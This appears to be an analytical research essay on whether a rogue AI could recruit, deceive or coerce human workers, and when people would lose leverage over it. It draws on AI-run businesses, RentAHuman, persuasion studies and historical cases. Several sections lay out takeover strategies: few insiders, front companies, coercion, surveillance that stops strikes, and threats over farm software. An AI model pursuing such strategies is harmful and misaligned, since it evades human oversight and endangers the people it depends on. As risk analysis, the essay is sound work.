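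Luna found it harder to keep the staff organised than to hire them. It lost the rota the day after the shop opened. It also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee was late to 17 of 23 shifts. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning, and decided on dismissal only after someone at the lab asked it a question that Andon's chief executive admitted was leading. The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months.

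The human staff also couldn't do much when the agent was unavailable. Two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs in June, but Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee to take money. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. An AI that relied on recruited humans to repair its cooling system would have a serious problem if their manager were equally unreliable.

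These failures may not last. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't the strongest model available, and better memory tools could fix a fault like losing track of a document. But a rogue AI would still lack the help that Andon Labs gave Luna. The founders signed the lease and helped with permits, and the lab legally employs everyone in the shop. Somebody would have to do the same for a rogue AI, and that person would see much of what was going on.

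Andon Labs has also opened a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, held phone interviews and made offers by itself. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that the agent also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers, which they called the "Hall of Shame". These baristas already knew that their boss was an AI, but in a business where the staff weren't supposed to know, purchases like these might make them wonder whether it was.

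### A marketplace with many workers and few AIs

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, opened on 1 February 2026. In the first week the site claimed 70,000 registered people, but Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs* counted only about 70 connected agents. It also cited an estimate that 13% of users had linked a cryptocurrency wallet, which was how the site paid people at the time. Gizmodo found one person who claimed to have done a job and been paid.

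Becher (2026) reports in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that nearly 600,000 people had registered on the site by 11 March. Becher counted 11,300 active "bounties", the site's name for paid tasks, and a co-founder said more than 5,500 jobs had been completed. No outside researcher seems to have checked that figure. RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no total for completed jobs.

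Even the number of tasks may be smaller than it looks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found 303. Those listings had places for 12,049 workers, the same number the homepage gave as its total of bounties. Becher's figure probably also counts places rather than listings.

Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker anywhere. One researcher tried a job himself, following a public Instagram page and sending a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted his application or paid him.

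Mehta and Deshkumar also tried to find out who was hiring. Of the 303 listings, 99 had come through channels meant for software, though a person can use those channels too, and an AI can use the ordinary website. The site labelled the poster as human on 300 listings, including all 99 that came through the software channels, so people who accepted work there could not reliably tell whether their employer was an AI.

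*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined the market again on 31 May. Of 779 listings that offered a real task, 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, under just 20 different names. Three-quarters of the 72 required physical action, compared with 45% of those labelled human, but 30 of them were for research fieldwork. Posters had already cancelled more than half of all the listings. Almost a third of the listings required workers to prove who they were, although nobody had verified the employers' labels.

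Two people who tried to earn money there reported receiving nothing. A WIRED reporter offered himself for $5 an hour and made no money in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. Every task he found was advertising for AI start-ups. When he hesitated over an offer of $110 to deliver flowers, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours. *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, from the Romanian channel Antena 3, describes another publicised case, in which an AI hired a man in Mexico to release a captured lobster into the sea. Human operators supervised the entire process, and the man said he never received his money.

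RentAHuman is good evidence that willing people are easy to find. Hundreds of thousands knowingly signed up to work for AIs within six weeks. But signing up takes a few minutes, and none of the listings that researchers have described resembles a year's work at a substation.

The site also looks like a poor place to hide. Journalists were trying out jobs within weeks, and two independent researchers downloaded every open listing in the same month. The researchers' seven simple screening rules flagged 52 listings as security risks, with only one false alarm. A platform that wanted to find suspicious employers could do the same, with far more information about who was paying.

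Each worker sees much less than the platform does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that an agent that hires people gains their physical abilities, while responsibility spreads along a chain of people and software. Someone who collects a parcel may have committed no crime and may not know about the larger plan, in which case she couldn't expose it.

### Persuasion and loyalty

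An AI doesn't need to be especially persuasive to get someone to take a well-paid job. Persuasion would matter more if a worker became suspicious and was deciding whether to tell someone.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving almost 7,000 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, typically for 14 minutes, then rated it again. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

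The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI pretending to be a person might have to keep to the same limits. It would still argue as well as some of the best debaters in the world, but it would no longer beat them.

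Nobody in these experiments had to keep a secret or risk prison. A donor gives money once, while a worker who protects a rogue AI has to keep deciding to do so, perhaps against the advice of her family or a lawyer. The results make it plausible that an AI could calm a worried employee in a single conversation, but they provide little evidence about whether she would still be calm a year later.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o offers some evidence about longer attachments. OpenAI removed the model in August 2025 and restored it after users objected. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the campaign, written over eight months. Another study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found signs of a personal bond with the model in 402 of 1,482 posts, or about 27%. Other users complained that OpenAI had removed a tool they had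 built their work around.

So people will campaign for months without pay to keep an AI available. But the campaign only delayed the model's retirement, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice. Posting is also easy, and we can't tell from the number of posts how many people were involved or what else they would have done.

The campaign was also public. If devoted users told the world that their AI was in danger, they would draw attention to an AI that needed to stay hidden. The AI might be able to ask its supporters for discretion, but the more supporters it had, the more likely one of them would be to talk.

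### People who have worked for hidden employers

Human organisations have often used workers who didn't know whom they served or what their work was for. Court cases and official histories give a better idea than the AI trials of how long such arrangements can last.

The US government says North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs with foreign companies. The workers pose as Americans or other foreigners, and some rely on people in the United States to keep company laptops in their homes. The FBI has warned that only some of these helpers know what they are involved in.

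Christina Chapman, who lived in Arizona, ran one such operation for about three years. The US Department of Justice said it deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. Messages in the court record show Chapman worrying about going to prison for falsifying federal documents, but the companies didn't know whom they were employing. The FBI searched her home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops, and in 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

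This is the closest parallel to a rogue AI that supports itself by doing remote work. The scheme needed only one person in a house, because everything else happened online and nobody had to maintain infrastructure such as pylons or pumps. It had an obvious weak point, since a single search put all of those laptops out of use.

Openly criminal jobs have ended much sooner. In March 2024, men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. The organiser, Dylan Earl, had taken the job online from people linked to Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, and police said others joined for what they thought would be easy money. Prosecutors charged Earl about five weeks after the fire, and he was later sentenced to 17 years in prison. The recruiters had found willing people cheaply and remotely, but got only one night's work from them before the police intervened.

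Recruits can even be deceived about the act itself. Two women who put a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at a Malaysian airport in 2017 said they had believed they were filming a prank. Police arrested both within three days, but several North Korean suspects had left the country on the day of the killing. Prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges against the women. An AI might accept losing its helpers this way if it needed them only once, but losing the people who ran its power station would be a disaster.

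Much larger workforces have worked without knowing what their work was for. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women, many just out of high school, watched dials and turned knobs on machines that separated uranium. Most did not learn what they were making until the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Kenneth Nichols, an army officer who helped run the project, recalled that the women outproduced the scientists who had designed the machines in a contest between the two groups.

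That supports the idea that an AI could divide a complicated job into parts that untrained people could do without understanding the whole. But the Oak Ridge workers knew who their employer was. They thought they were helping their government win a war, and the government had guards, censors and the law to protect the secret. When Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military waste, began asking about the plants, the Secretary of War persuaded him to stop. A rogue AI would have no one to stop such an inquiry, unless it had already won over a government. Even with this protection, Soviet spies got inside the project.

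Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, is a better example of skilled people working for years under a hidden owner. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970, and it sold rigged machines to more than a hundred countries. Most of its staff didn't know who owned it. Some engineers became suspicious about the designs, and one salesman spent nine months in an Iranian jail in the early 1990s, but the company kept operating until 2018. Journalists published the full story in 2020, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the main facts.

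The Crypto AG case is evidence against the assumption that a deception involving skilled people must fail within a year or two. Engineers did ordinary technical work there for decades, because it was also a real company with customers and managers, and because few of the staff had anything definite to reveal. However, it employed only a few hundred people, and the Swiss inquiry found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about the foreign ownership since 1993. The owners were friendly states, and the Swiss had reasons to leave them alone that wouldn't apply to a rogue AI.

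### From an errand to years of work

Whether a rogue AI is exposed depends at least as much on how many people know its secret as on how many work for it. Suppose *n* people know enough to expose it, and each has a chance *q* of doing so in any year. If they act independently, the chance that nobody has exposed it after *t* years is (1 − *q*)^(*nt*). The two values of *q* in the table are only illustrations.

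| People who know | Years | Secret survives if *q* is 1% | Secret survives if *q* is 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 | Less than 0.01% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | Almost zero | 37% |

A crew of roughly a thousand people could run a one-gigawatt data centre with its own nuclear plant. If all of them knew they were working for a rogue AI, and each had even a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the AI would almost certainly be exposed within months. Ten people, each with the same chance of reporting it, would probably keep the secret for several years.

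The calculation leaves out several things. People influence one another, so a whole crew might stay loyal or turn on the AI together. Somebody might report the AI and not be believed, as happens to many whistleblowers. Banks, tax inspectors and the AI's own developers could also discover it even if no worker reported it. Andon Labs could read Luna's logs, and a developer might have similar records of a rogue AI unless the AI had moved to computers the developer didn't control.

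An AI would therefore do best to let very few people know its real purpose and have everyone else work for an ordinary-looking business. The AI headquarters Karnofsky describes operates roughly this way, with a handful of human allies signing the leases. The electricians and guards could be told the truth about who paid them and what their jobs were, but only the allies would know what the data centre was for.

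The hardest jobs to do secretly are those with official oversight. Reactor operators need licences, and inspectors visit the plant. A fab needs machines from suppliers who send their own engineers to install them. An AI could have its own nuclear plant or fab only through a front company that satisfied the regulators, inspectors and suppliers. Buying electricity and chips from other companies would require far less concealment, so an AI has a strong reason to remain a customer for as long as it can.

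No AI trial has involved anything close to this kind of work. Bengt employed one man for one job, and Luna managed a couple of shop workers for a few months with regular help from the lab. The longest human deceptions had experienced managers who could meet their staff, notice a bad mood and deal with inspectors in person. An AI hiding that it was an AI would have to do all this by phone and email, or trust a human manager, who would then know more than anyone else on site.

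On the other hand, an AI may come to have less need to deceive the people it recruits. Andon's chief executive expects AIs to run whole companies and employ people. An AI boss is now unusual enough to attract reporters, but once thousands of legitimate businesses have one, a technician who discovers that she works for an AI will have no reason to be alarmed. Some people already work for an AI knowingly because they need the job. One of Luna's remaining employees told TIME, "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work."

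## Whether people would keep working for an openly hostile AI

If people discovered a rogue AI, the workers in its supply chain would have to decide whether to keep working. In his debate with Cotra, Lee doubted that people would let an AI direct them through cameras and earpieces, though he put this partly as a hope. Some people who argue online about AI risk disagree, saying that enslavement worked in the past and that people are bad at organising revolts. They add that plenty of workers already dislike how large companies behave but can't change it, and that a police officer will arrest a stranger because a computer shows a warrant. Others reply that the AI's opponents would include governments with nuclear weapons, so the fight would look more like the Second World War than a slave revolt.

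Harrison (2013), in *The Economics of Coercion and Conflict*, points out that coercion leaves a person with a choice, but only among options that make her worse off than before. An engineer threatened by an AI can still refuse. Whether she does depends on how much harm refusing would bring her and whether it would achieve anything.

### What occupiers took from industrial countries

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, concluded that an occupier can exploit a modern industrial society if it is ruthless enough to crush opposition and force people to collaborate. Many political scientists had thought that such a conquest could not be profitable, because people would strike, sabotage machines and work slowly, and the occupier would spend more on controlling them than it gained. Liberman studied the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the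 Japanese empire and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. By his conservative estimate, a conquered country was worth about half as much economically as a committed ally.

According to *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks, 1999), a reply to Liberman's book, Liberman also thought modern life had made exploitation easier. He argued that cameras, microphones and databases help the police at least as much as they help rebels, and that an occupier can tell people who no longer grow their own food to work or starve. Both points would apply even more strongly to an AI that controlled food deliveries and could watch every camera at once.

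France is the most striking case. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) estimates that French payments to Germany were about 37% of GDP in 1941 and 1942, and 55% in 1943. Over the whole occupation, the payments totalled more than a year of pre-war output. The GDP figures leave out a large black market, so the true shares were somewhat lower.

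Germany got most of this without seizing goods by force. It charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost, and fixed an exchange rate that made French goods cheap for German buyers. The Bank of France created the money, and the Germans spent it in France. A French finance official later wrote that the Germans always paid properly, but with money they had stolen from the French. The collaborating Vichy government kept control of economic policy and decided how to raise the money. Most French politicians saw cooperation as a lesser evil than violent seizure, and this kept Germany's costs low.

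A steelworker in occupied France could help Germany without ever agreeing to, by going to the same factory and taking his wages in francs from the same employer. A rogue AI that controlled a government could benefit in the same way, even if every worker knew the AI was in charge.

It couldn't take that much for long, though. Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports the researchers' conclusion that the French payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact". The French economy shrank quickly under the burden. *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008), the published version of the study, adds that Germany's draft of French labour and a fall in real wages made the decline worse. The occupation lasted four years, but an AI that needed people for several decades would have to leave them enough to raise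 and train the next generation.

Brooks thinks Liberman's choice of cases favours countries that were easy to control. A study of successful conquests leaves out people who fought off the invader, such as the British in the Second World War, and they would probably have been hard to rule as well. In *Vassals can be good for you*, a sceptical review of Liberman's book, Danchev asks whether conquest pays in Bosnia or Chechnya. This bias in the choice of cases is especially relevant to an AI, which would have less freedom than Germany to pick an easy country because it would need the chip engineers wherever they lived.

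Brooks also argues that advanced economies have become harder to exploit. A supervisor can see whether a miner is digging, but not whether an engineer staring at a screen is solving a problem or stalling. Machines lose much of their value without the people who know how to run them. Companies also spread production over many countries, so a conqueror may capture only a small part of the supply chain, and foreign firms will start looking for other suppliers. Brooks admits that none of these arguments is decisive alone. The argument about dispersed production fits chips very well, since an AI that ruled Taiwan would have TSMC's fabs but still need ASML to service the machines inside them.

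Liberman and Brooks disagree about whether conquest is profitable, but an AI might not care about profit. Brooks cites an estimate that the Soviet empire cost up to 3% of Soviet national output in 1980, mostly in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union still held Eastern Europe for more than forty years, and people there kept working throughout. An AI that needed chips to survive might accept equally large losses.

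### What forced labour can produce

Germany fought for years in the Second World War with the help of millions of people who wanted it to lose. In September 1944, about 7.5 million foreign workers and prisoners of war made up roughly a fifth of its workforce. Its war economy would probably have collapsed by 1942 without foreign labour. In *Forced Labor in the Third Reich*, Spoerer does not count workers from neutral and friendly countries as forced labourers, because they could go home, but he warns that "voluntary" is a doubtful word for people from occupied countries, because the German authorities put pressure on them.

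How much forced laborers in Nazi Germany produced depended heavily on how they were treated. The surviving estimates are rough, but German firms generally rated the productivity of western European civilians not far below that of German workers. They rated Soviet prisoners and concentration-camp inmates, whom their captors starved, much lower.

Camp prisoners nevertheless assembled one of the most advanced weapons of the war, the V-2 rocket, in tunnels near the German town of Nordhausen. German engineers directed the work, and guards hanged prisoners they suspected of sabotage. About a third of the roughly 60,000 prisoners who passed through the camp died. Many of the rockets failed, but the design itself was unreliable, so it's hard to tell how much sabotage contributed.

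In the economic model in Fenoaltea's *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, close supervision and pain can get more out of people when a job mostly needs effort, but ordinary rewards work better when it needs care. A frightened worker may dig faster but not report that a bearing sounds wrong. Many of the remaining human tasks in a fab or a power station need care, so an AI that relied on threats would probably get poor work on the tasks where quality matters most.

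A hostile AI could also offer its captives rewards. From the late 1930s, the Soviet secret police ran prison design offices for arrested engineers, and in one of them Andrei Tupolev and his team designed a successful bomber. The engineers ate better than other prisoners and could hope for release, which Tupolev got in 1941. Captive experts can do excellent work, but many of these engineers probably also wanted to defend their country against Germany, and few people would want to defend a rogue AI.

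Close monitoring might reduce careless work. Hachtmann's *Fordism and Unfree Labour* describes the assembly line in Nazi Germany as a "technology of domination" as well as a way to organise production. The line sets the pace, so a supervisor can easily spot anyone who falls behind. An AI that gave instructions through an earpiece and watched each step could extend this control to jobs that don't fit on a line, such as repairing a pump. It would still miss faults that the camera couldn't see, such as a loose bolt.

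Criminal gangs in Southeast Asia force people to work at computers in scam compounds. In August 2023 the UN human rights office reported that gangs might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia, and making them defraud strangers online. Many of the victims were well educated and spoke several languages. The gangs took their passports, claimed they owed large debts, and beat or tortured those who resisted.

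These gangs have got skilled work out of educated people on a huge scale, which counts against the idea that modern workers would refuse. But the gangs can judge each captive by the money she brings in, and they lose little if one works badly. A single reactor operator working badly could leave an AI without power. The gangs also have human guards, and often protection from local militias or officials.

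### Refusing together

A ruler can usually punish or replace one worker who refuses. The American political scientist Gene Sharp argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that this stops working when enough people refuse together, because a ruler's power comes from other people. The ruler needs officials to carry out his orders, experts to lend him their skills, workers to keep the trains running and police to punish the disobedient. These people obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or a lack of confidence in themselves. If they all stop obeying, the ruler has no power left, because he can't do their jobs himself.

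Sharp's theory mostly fits an AI without robots, which would need human labor even more than a dictator does. But the theory depends on the police being people, who can also stop obeying. All the coercers described so far had human guards, whereas an AI with armed drones could shoot strikers without anyone's consent.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared the success rates of 323 mass resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns attract more people, which makes soldiers and officials more likely to change sides. Chenoweth later reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, partly because they relied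 more on street protests and less on strikes.

People would probably do worse than this against an AI. Chenoweth and Stephan could count only campaigns that grew large enough to notice, and an AI that read everyone's messages could stop most campaigns well before they reached that size. Drones also wouldn't change sides out of sympathy, as soldiers with relatives in the crowd might. People would have to rely more on withholding work, which would only put pressure on the AI if it needed that work.

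Shulman expects an AI's surveillance to defeat any armed rebellion. In his interview with Patel, he also mentions a device from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* that combines a microphone and camera with a poison injector or explosive, which an AI can set off remotely. He adds that an AI could release a deadly disease and give the cure only to people who surrendered.

Deadly threats are less useful against someone whose work the AI can't do without. If only one engineer in the area can repair a cooling system, killing her leaves it broken. The AI could threaten her family instead, but it would still struggle to tell whether she was really trying. She could also sabotage the machines the AI ran on, whereas a prisoner in a rocket factory could only spoil a rocket. The AI could protect itself by keeping copies at other sites.

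Strikes can also do more harm to the strikers' own side than to the enemy. In September 1944 about 30,000 Dutch railway workers stopped work at the request of their government in exile to help an Allied advance. The Germans brought in their own crews to run military trains and blocked food shipments to the western Netherlands for several weeks. Around 20,000 people died in the famine that winter, though the strike was only one of its causes. An AI with a few loyal crews might similarly keep its own data centres running while nearby cities lost power.

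People have less to lose by rebelling if they expect to die anyway. In 1943, Jewish prisoners forced to work at the Treblinka and Sobibor death camps revolted because they believed the Germans would soon close the camps and kill them. Hundreds escaped, though the Germans caught and killed most of them. Workers who could see an AI building robots to replace them, and who expected it to kill them afterwards, would have a similar reason to rebel before the robots were ready. The AI would therefore need to convince them that it would treat them well later, or hide how close the robots were to being ready.

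### What governments could do

Governments could do much more than strikers, if they acted in time. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They found that AI companies' safety frameworks lack clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend agreed procedures, regular exercises, better tracking of computing resources and containment measures that people can use quickly. Without this preparation, officials might still be arguing about whether there was an emergency during the weeks when the AI was easiest to stop.

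Blocking payments would be a fairly easy first step. Banks can freeze the accounts of the AI's front companies, as they do for people under sanctions. Companies that issue dollar-backed stablecoins can freeze those too, but nobody can freeze bitcoin in the same way. A payment block would make it harder for the AI to hire people or buy supplies, but it would do little to stop people from working for the AI under threat.

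Governments could also stop chip sales, because few companies make advanced chips. Experience with China suggests that some chips would still get through. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024. Even a perfect embargo would act slowly, since the AI's existing chips could last for years.

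Cutting the power would work much faster. Data centres usually have diesel generators, but a one-gigawatt site would burn about 6 million litres of diesel a day, roughly 200 tanker loads, and police could fairly easily stop deliveries on that scale. A site with its own gas turbines would run until somebody closed the pipeline, and one with its own nuclear plant could run for much longer.

In February 2025, Thailand acted against the scam compounds by cutting off electricity, fuel and internet access to several areas just across the border in Myanmar. The compounds turned to generators and satellite internet. Over the next few weeks, under pressure from Thailand and China, local militias released about 7,000 people, but the scams continued. That October, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 of its satellite internet terminals near suspected compounds. An AI would find it much harder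 to switch to generators, because a large data centre needs far more power than a building full of laptops. But it might plan for a power cut more carefully than the gangs did.

Seizing the sites would stop the AI more permanently, provided governments knew where all its copies were. If it was running in five countries, police would have to raid all five at about the same time, or the remaining copies could spread. Some governments might hesitate if the data centres also served hospitals and banks.

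A state that made the kind of bargain Shulman describes would weaken all four measures. It could supply electricity, move money through its own central bank, buy chips through front companies and defend the data centres with its army. It could also provide human guards and order its citizens to work for the AI. A friendly power can make sanctions harder to enforce, as Russia did for North Korea. In March 2024, while Russia was using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

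The alliance would have its own weaknesses. The AI would depend on ministers, generals and power-station crews who could change their minds. Other countries could also refuse to trade with its host, which would then need a large stock of foreign equipment or several friendly countries to supply it.

### Twenty groups that all have to cooperate

The more groups of workers an AI can't do without, the more likely it is to be stopped by a refusal. Suppose it needs 20 groups, such as reactor operators, grid engineers and lithography technicians, and will fail if any one of them refuses. If each group has a 95% chance of complying and decides independently, the chance that they all comply is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the AI would probably fail.

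Now suppose each group has one substitute, which also has an independent 95% chance of complying. A job goes undone only if both refuse, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The chance that all 20 jobs get done is then 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%.

These results assume that workers decide independently, but people facing the same hostile AI would influence one another. If fear or solidarity meant that all the workers complied or all refused, the AI's chance of success would be 95% with or without substitutes. Solidarity could also make substitutes unwilling to replace strikers, while public punishment could frighten people into complying. The table gives illustrative cases in which the 20 jobs remain independent of one another.

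| Situation | Chance that all 20 jobs get done |
| --- | --- |
| Each group complies with 95% probability, no substitutes | 36% |
| The same, with an independent substitute for each group | 95% |
| The same, but a substitute has only a 50% chance of replacing a group that refuses | 60% |
| Fear raises each group's compliance to 99%, no substitutes | 82% |
| Solidarity lowers it to 80%, no substitutes | 1% |
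| Solidarity lowers it to 80%, with an independent substitute that is equally reluctant | 44% |

Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the 95% could be far too high or far too low. People can also do their work badly without refusing to do it, which might be a bigger problem for the AI than an open strike. Substitutes may not exist, especially for specialists such as lithography engineers.

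A stockpile of chips that lasted several years might cut the number of indispensable groups to, say, the five that kept the AI's power and cooling running. With no substitutes for any group, the chance that all the indispensable groups would comply would then rise from 36% to 77%. But if each group made a new, independent decision every year, the chance that all five would comply for five years would be only 28%.

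## When human leverage would end

People currently have three kinds of leverage over an AI: they can switch it off, they can refuse to work for it, and it can't survive without them. They could lose each at a different time, but people who argue about dependence often treat the losses as one event.

### Three dates

People can switch an AI off as long as they know where it is running and can get to the hardware. They lose that ability if it copies itself onto computers they can't find, or if an army guards its data centres. In Karnofsky's headquarters scenario, they lose it while human workers are still making all the chips.

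Workers can organise a refusal only if they know whom they are working for and can trust one another. Organising one becomes impossible once the AI can spot every strike before it starts, or controls a government that can order people back to work.

The AI needs people until it becomes self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. AI Impacts argues that an AI would be foolish to kill everyone before then, but that is no reason to think people could still switch it off right up to that point.

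AIs could stop needing human workers before or after people lose the ability to shut them down. Companies could automate every mine, fab and power station with AIs that don't need people but still shut down when told to. Alternatively, an AI could capture a government and rule human workers for decades before robots could replace them.

Cotra's definition also counts all AIs together. The whole AI population might be self-sufficient while a rogue AI that controlled 5% of it was not, because other AIs ran the power stations and obeyed their owners. People could tell those AIs to stop supplying the rogue AI, and so might have a lot of leverage even if nobody had worked in a power station for years.

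### What a refusal needs to succeed

Refusing to work seems to give people leverage only under three conditions, which nobody in this debate spells out. People must control an input that the AI can't replace before its reserves run out. They must also be able to act together and to withstand the stoppage for longer than the AI can.

Let *B* be the time the AI can run without the input, *R* the time it would take to replace the input, and *H* the time people can hold out. People who cut off the input today succeed if *B* is shorter than both *R* and *H*. If they first need time *O* to organise, and the AI notices at the beginning, it can start working on a replacement during that time, so *B* must be shorter than both *R* − *O* and *H*. The AI might also use the delay to stockpile, which would lengthen *B*.

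Full automation ends this kind of leverage by reducing *R* to zero. An AI can end it sooner by capturing a government or monitoring everyone's messages, because people then take much longer to organise or never do. People can also lose it by becoming so dependent on AI that they can't go without it for even a few days.

### A power cut and a chip embargo

An AI that loses grid electricity can run only briefly on stored fuel. Suppose it runs at one known site with three days of diesel, and would need a year to build its own power station. If people take two months to agree to cut the power, the station is still ten months from completion when they do, and the AI shuts down three days later. People could keep the power off for years, because the site's other customers can move elsewhere. Very few people have to cooperate, mainly the grid operator and the police who stop the fuel lorries.

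Suppose the AI also has copies at small sites that nobody has found, each with six weeks of fuel. To shut them down, people would have to cut the power to the whole country. If hospitals, water pumps and food shops can manage for only two weeks, people will restore the power before the copies run out of fuel. People would then have lost their leverage because they can't find the copies, even though the AI has no useful robots and can't generate its own electricity once that fuel is gone.

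Chips have a much longer buffer. Suppose the AI needs at least half of its existing chips and 8% fail each year, so its stock lasts about eight years. If the AI can build its own chip industry in five years, an embargo fails even if every country joins. If it needs fifteen years, an embargo could work, but countries would have to maintain it for eight. If five countries are essential and each has an independent 95% chance of staying in each year, the chance that all five stay in for eight years is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

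| What people withhold | AI's buffer | Time to replace it | How long people can hold out | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power to one known site | 3 days | 1 year | Years | The AI shuts down |
| Power to a whole country | 6 weeks | 1 year | 2 weeks | People give up first |
| Chips, if the AI can replace the industry quickly | 8 years | 5 years | Unclear | The AI replaces them first |
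| Chips, if it can't | 8 years | 15 years | Unclear, 13% chance of 8 years in this example | The AI runs short if the embargo lasts |

These numbers are invented, but they show that an AI can depend completely on human chipmakers and still face little threat from them.

An embargo would hurt an AI much sooner if the AI were trying to grow, because it would get no new chips from the first day. If rival AIs doubled their computing power every year, after eight years they would have 256 times what they started with, while the embargoed AI would have half of what it started with. That gap would help people only if they could trust the rivals.

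### What it would cost people

People could become unable to hold out against a rogue AI if it could shut down farm machinery. In Noahpinion, Noah Smith worries that once AI writes the software for tractors and harvesters, an AI could stop them by wiping the code, hacking in or sending out a malicious update.

Switching off the AI that wrote a tractor's software wouldn't stop the tractor. The installed code would keep running until something needed fixing, so people have a buffer too, though sabotage would be much worse. Smith estimates that people would begin to starve within a few weeks. That may be too short, since he is describing farm machinery in developed countries and the world usually stores several months' worth of grain. But people would still have to mill and deliver the grain, using machines that also run on software.

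Smith thinks there is a good chance that in ten years there won't be enough human coders to repair broken farm software. He cites a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which programmers had to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about ideas they had used a few minutes earlier. The trial is weak evidence that a whole profession will forget its skills, but companies may also train fewer programmers if AI does most of the work.

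He doesn't rank this among his main fears, because he expects many competing AIs. If one sabotaged the harvesters, people could ask another to repair them. This remedy fails if the AIs collude, or if the rogue AI locks everyone else out of the machines. It also works less well if most farm software comes from one developer's model, since the obvious replacement might have the same fault.

An AI could exploit this dependence without stopping any machines, for example by warning a government that the harvest would fail if anyone cut the AI's power. If it still needed human workers, starving the whole world would kill the people it relied on, but it could threaten a country whose workers it didn't need. Officials would have to decide whether to believe the threat, probably without a quick way to check the software.

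### Forecasts of self-sufficiency

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. In her example, a plague kills everyone in early 2036, and the AIs could probably survive and grow for centuries afterward.

Cotra and Lee debated when human leverage would end. Lee said the earliest date that sounded plausible was twenty years away, and he gave less than a 10% chance that it would end by then. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never end.

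Lee's experience with delivery robots has made him cautious. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's wheeled robots, which deliver lunch, at George Mason University. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, engineering work and low profit margins slowed their spread.

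He expects humanoid robots to face similar problems on a larger scale. He thinks it will take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the characteristics of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. He also thinks matching the human hand may require a different kind of technology, because a steel finger doesn't heal the way a human finger does.

Cotra expects AI research to speed up first. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she guesses that within a couple of years, AIs will be able to make at least some progress in AI research without people. She thinks they could matter more to that research than humans do a couple of years after that, and do better without humans within another year, for a total of about five years.

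The AIs produced by this process could probably learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need. Cotra thinks the remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Her ten-year forecast leaves roughly five years for this, although the two kinds of work could overlap. Lee allows at least twice as long just to mass-produce robots that already work.

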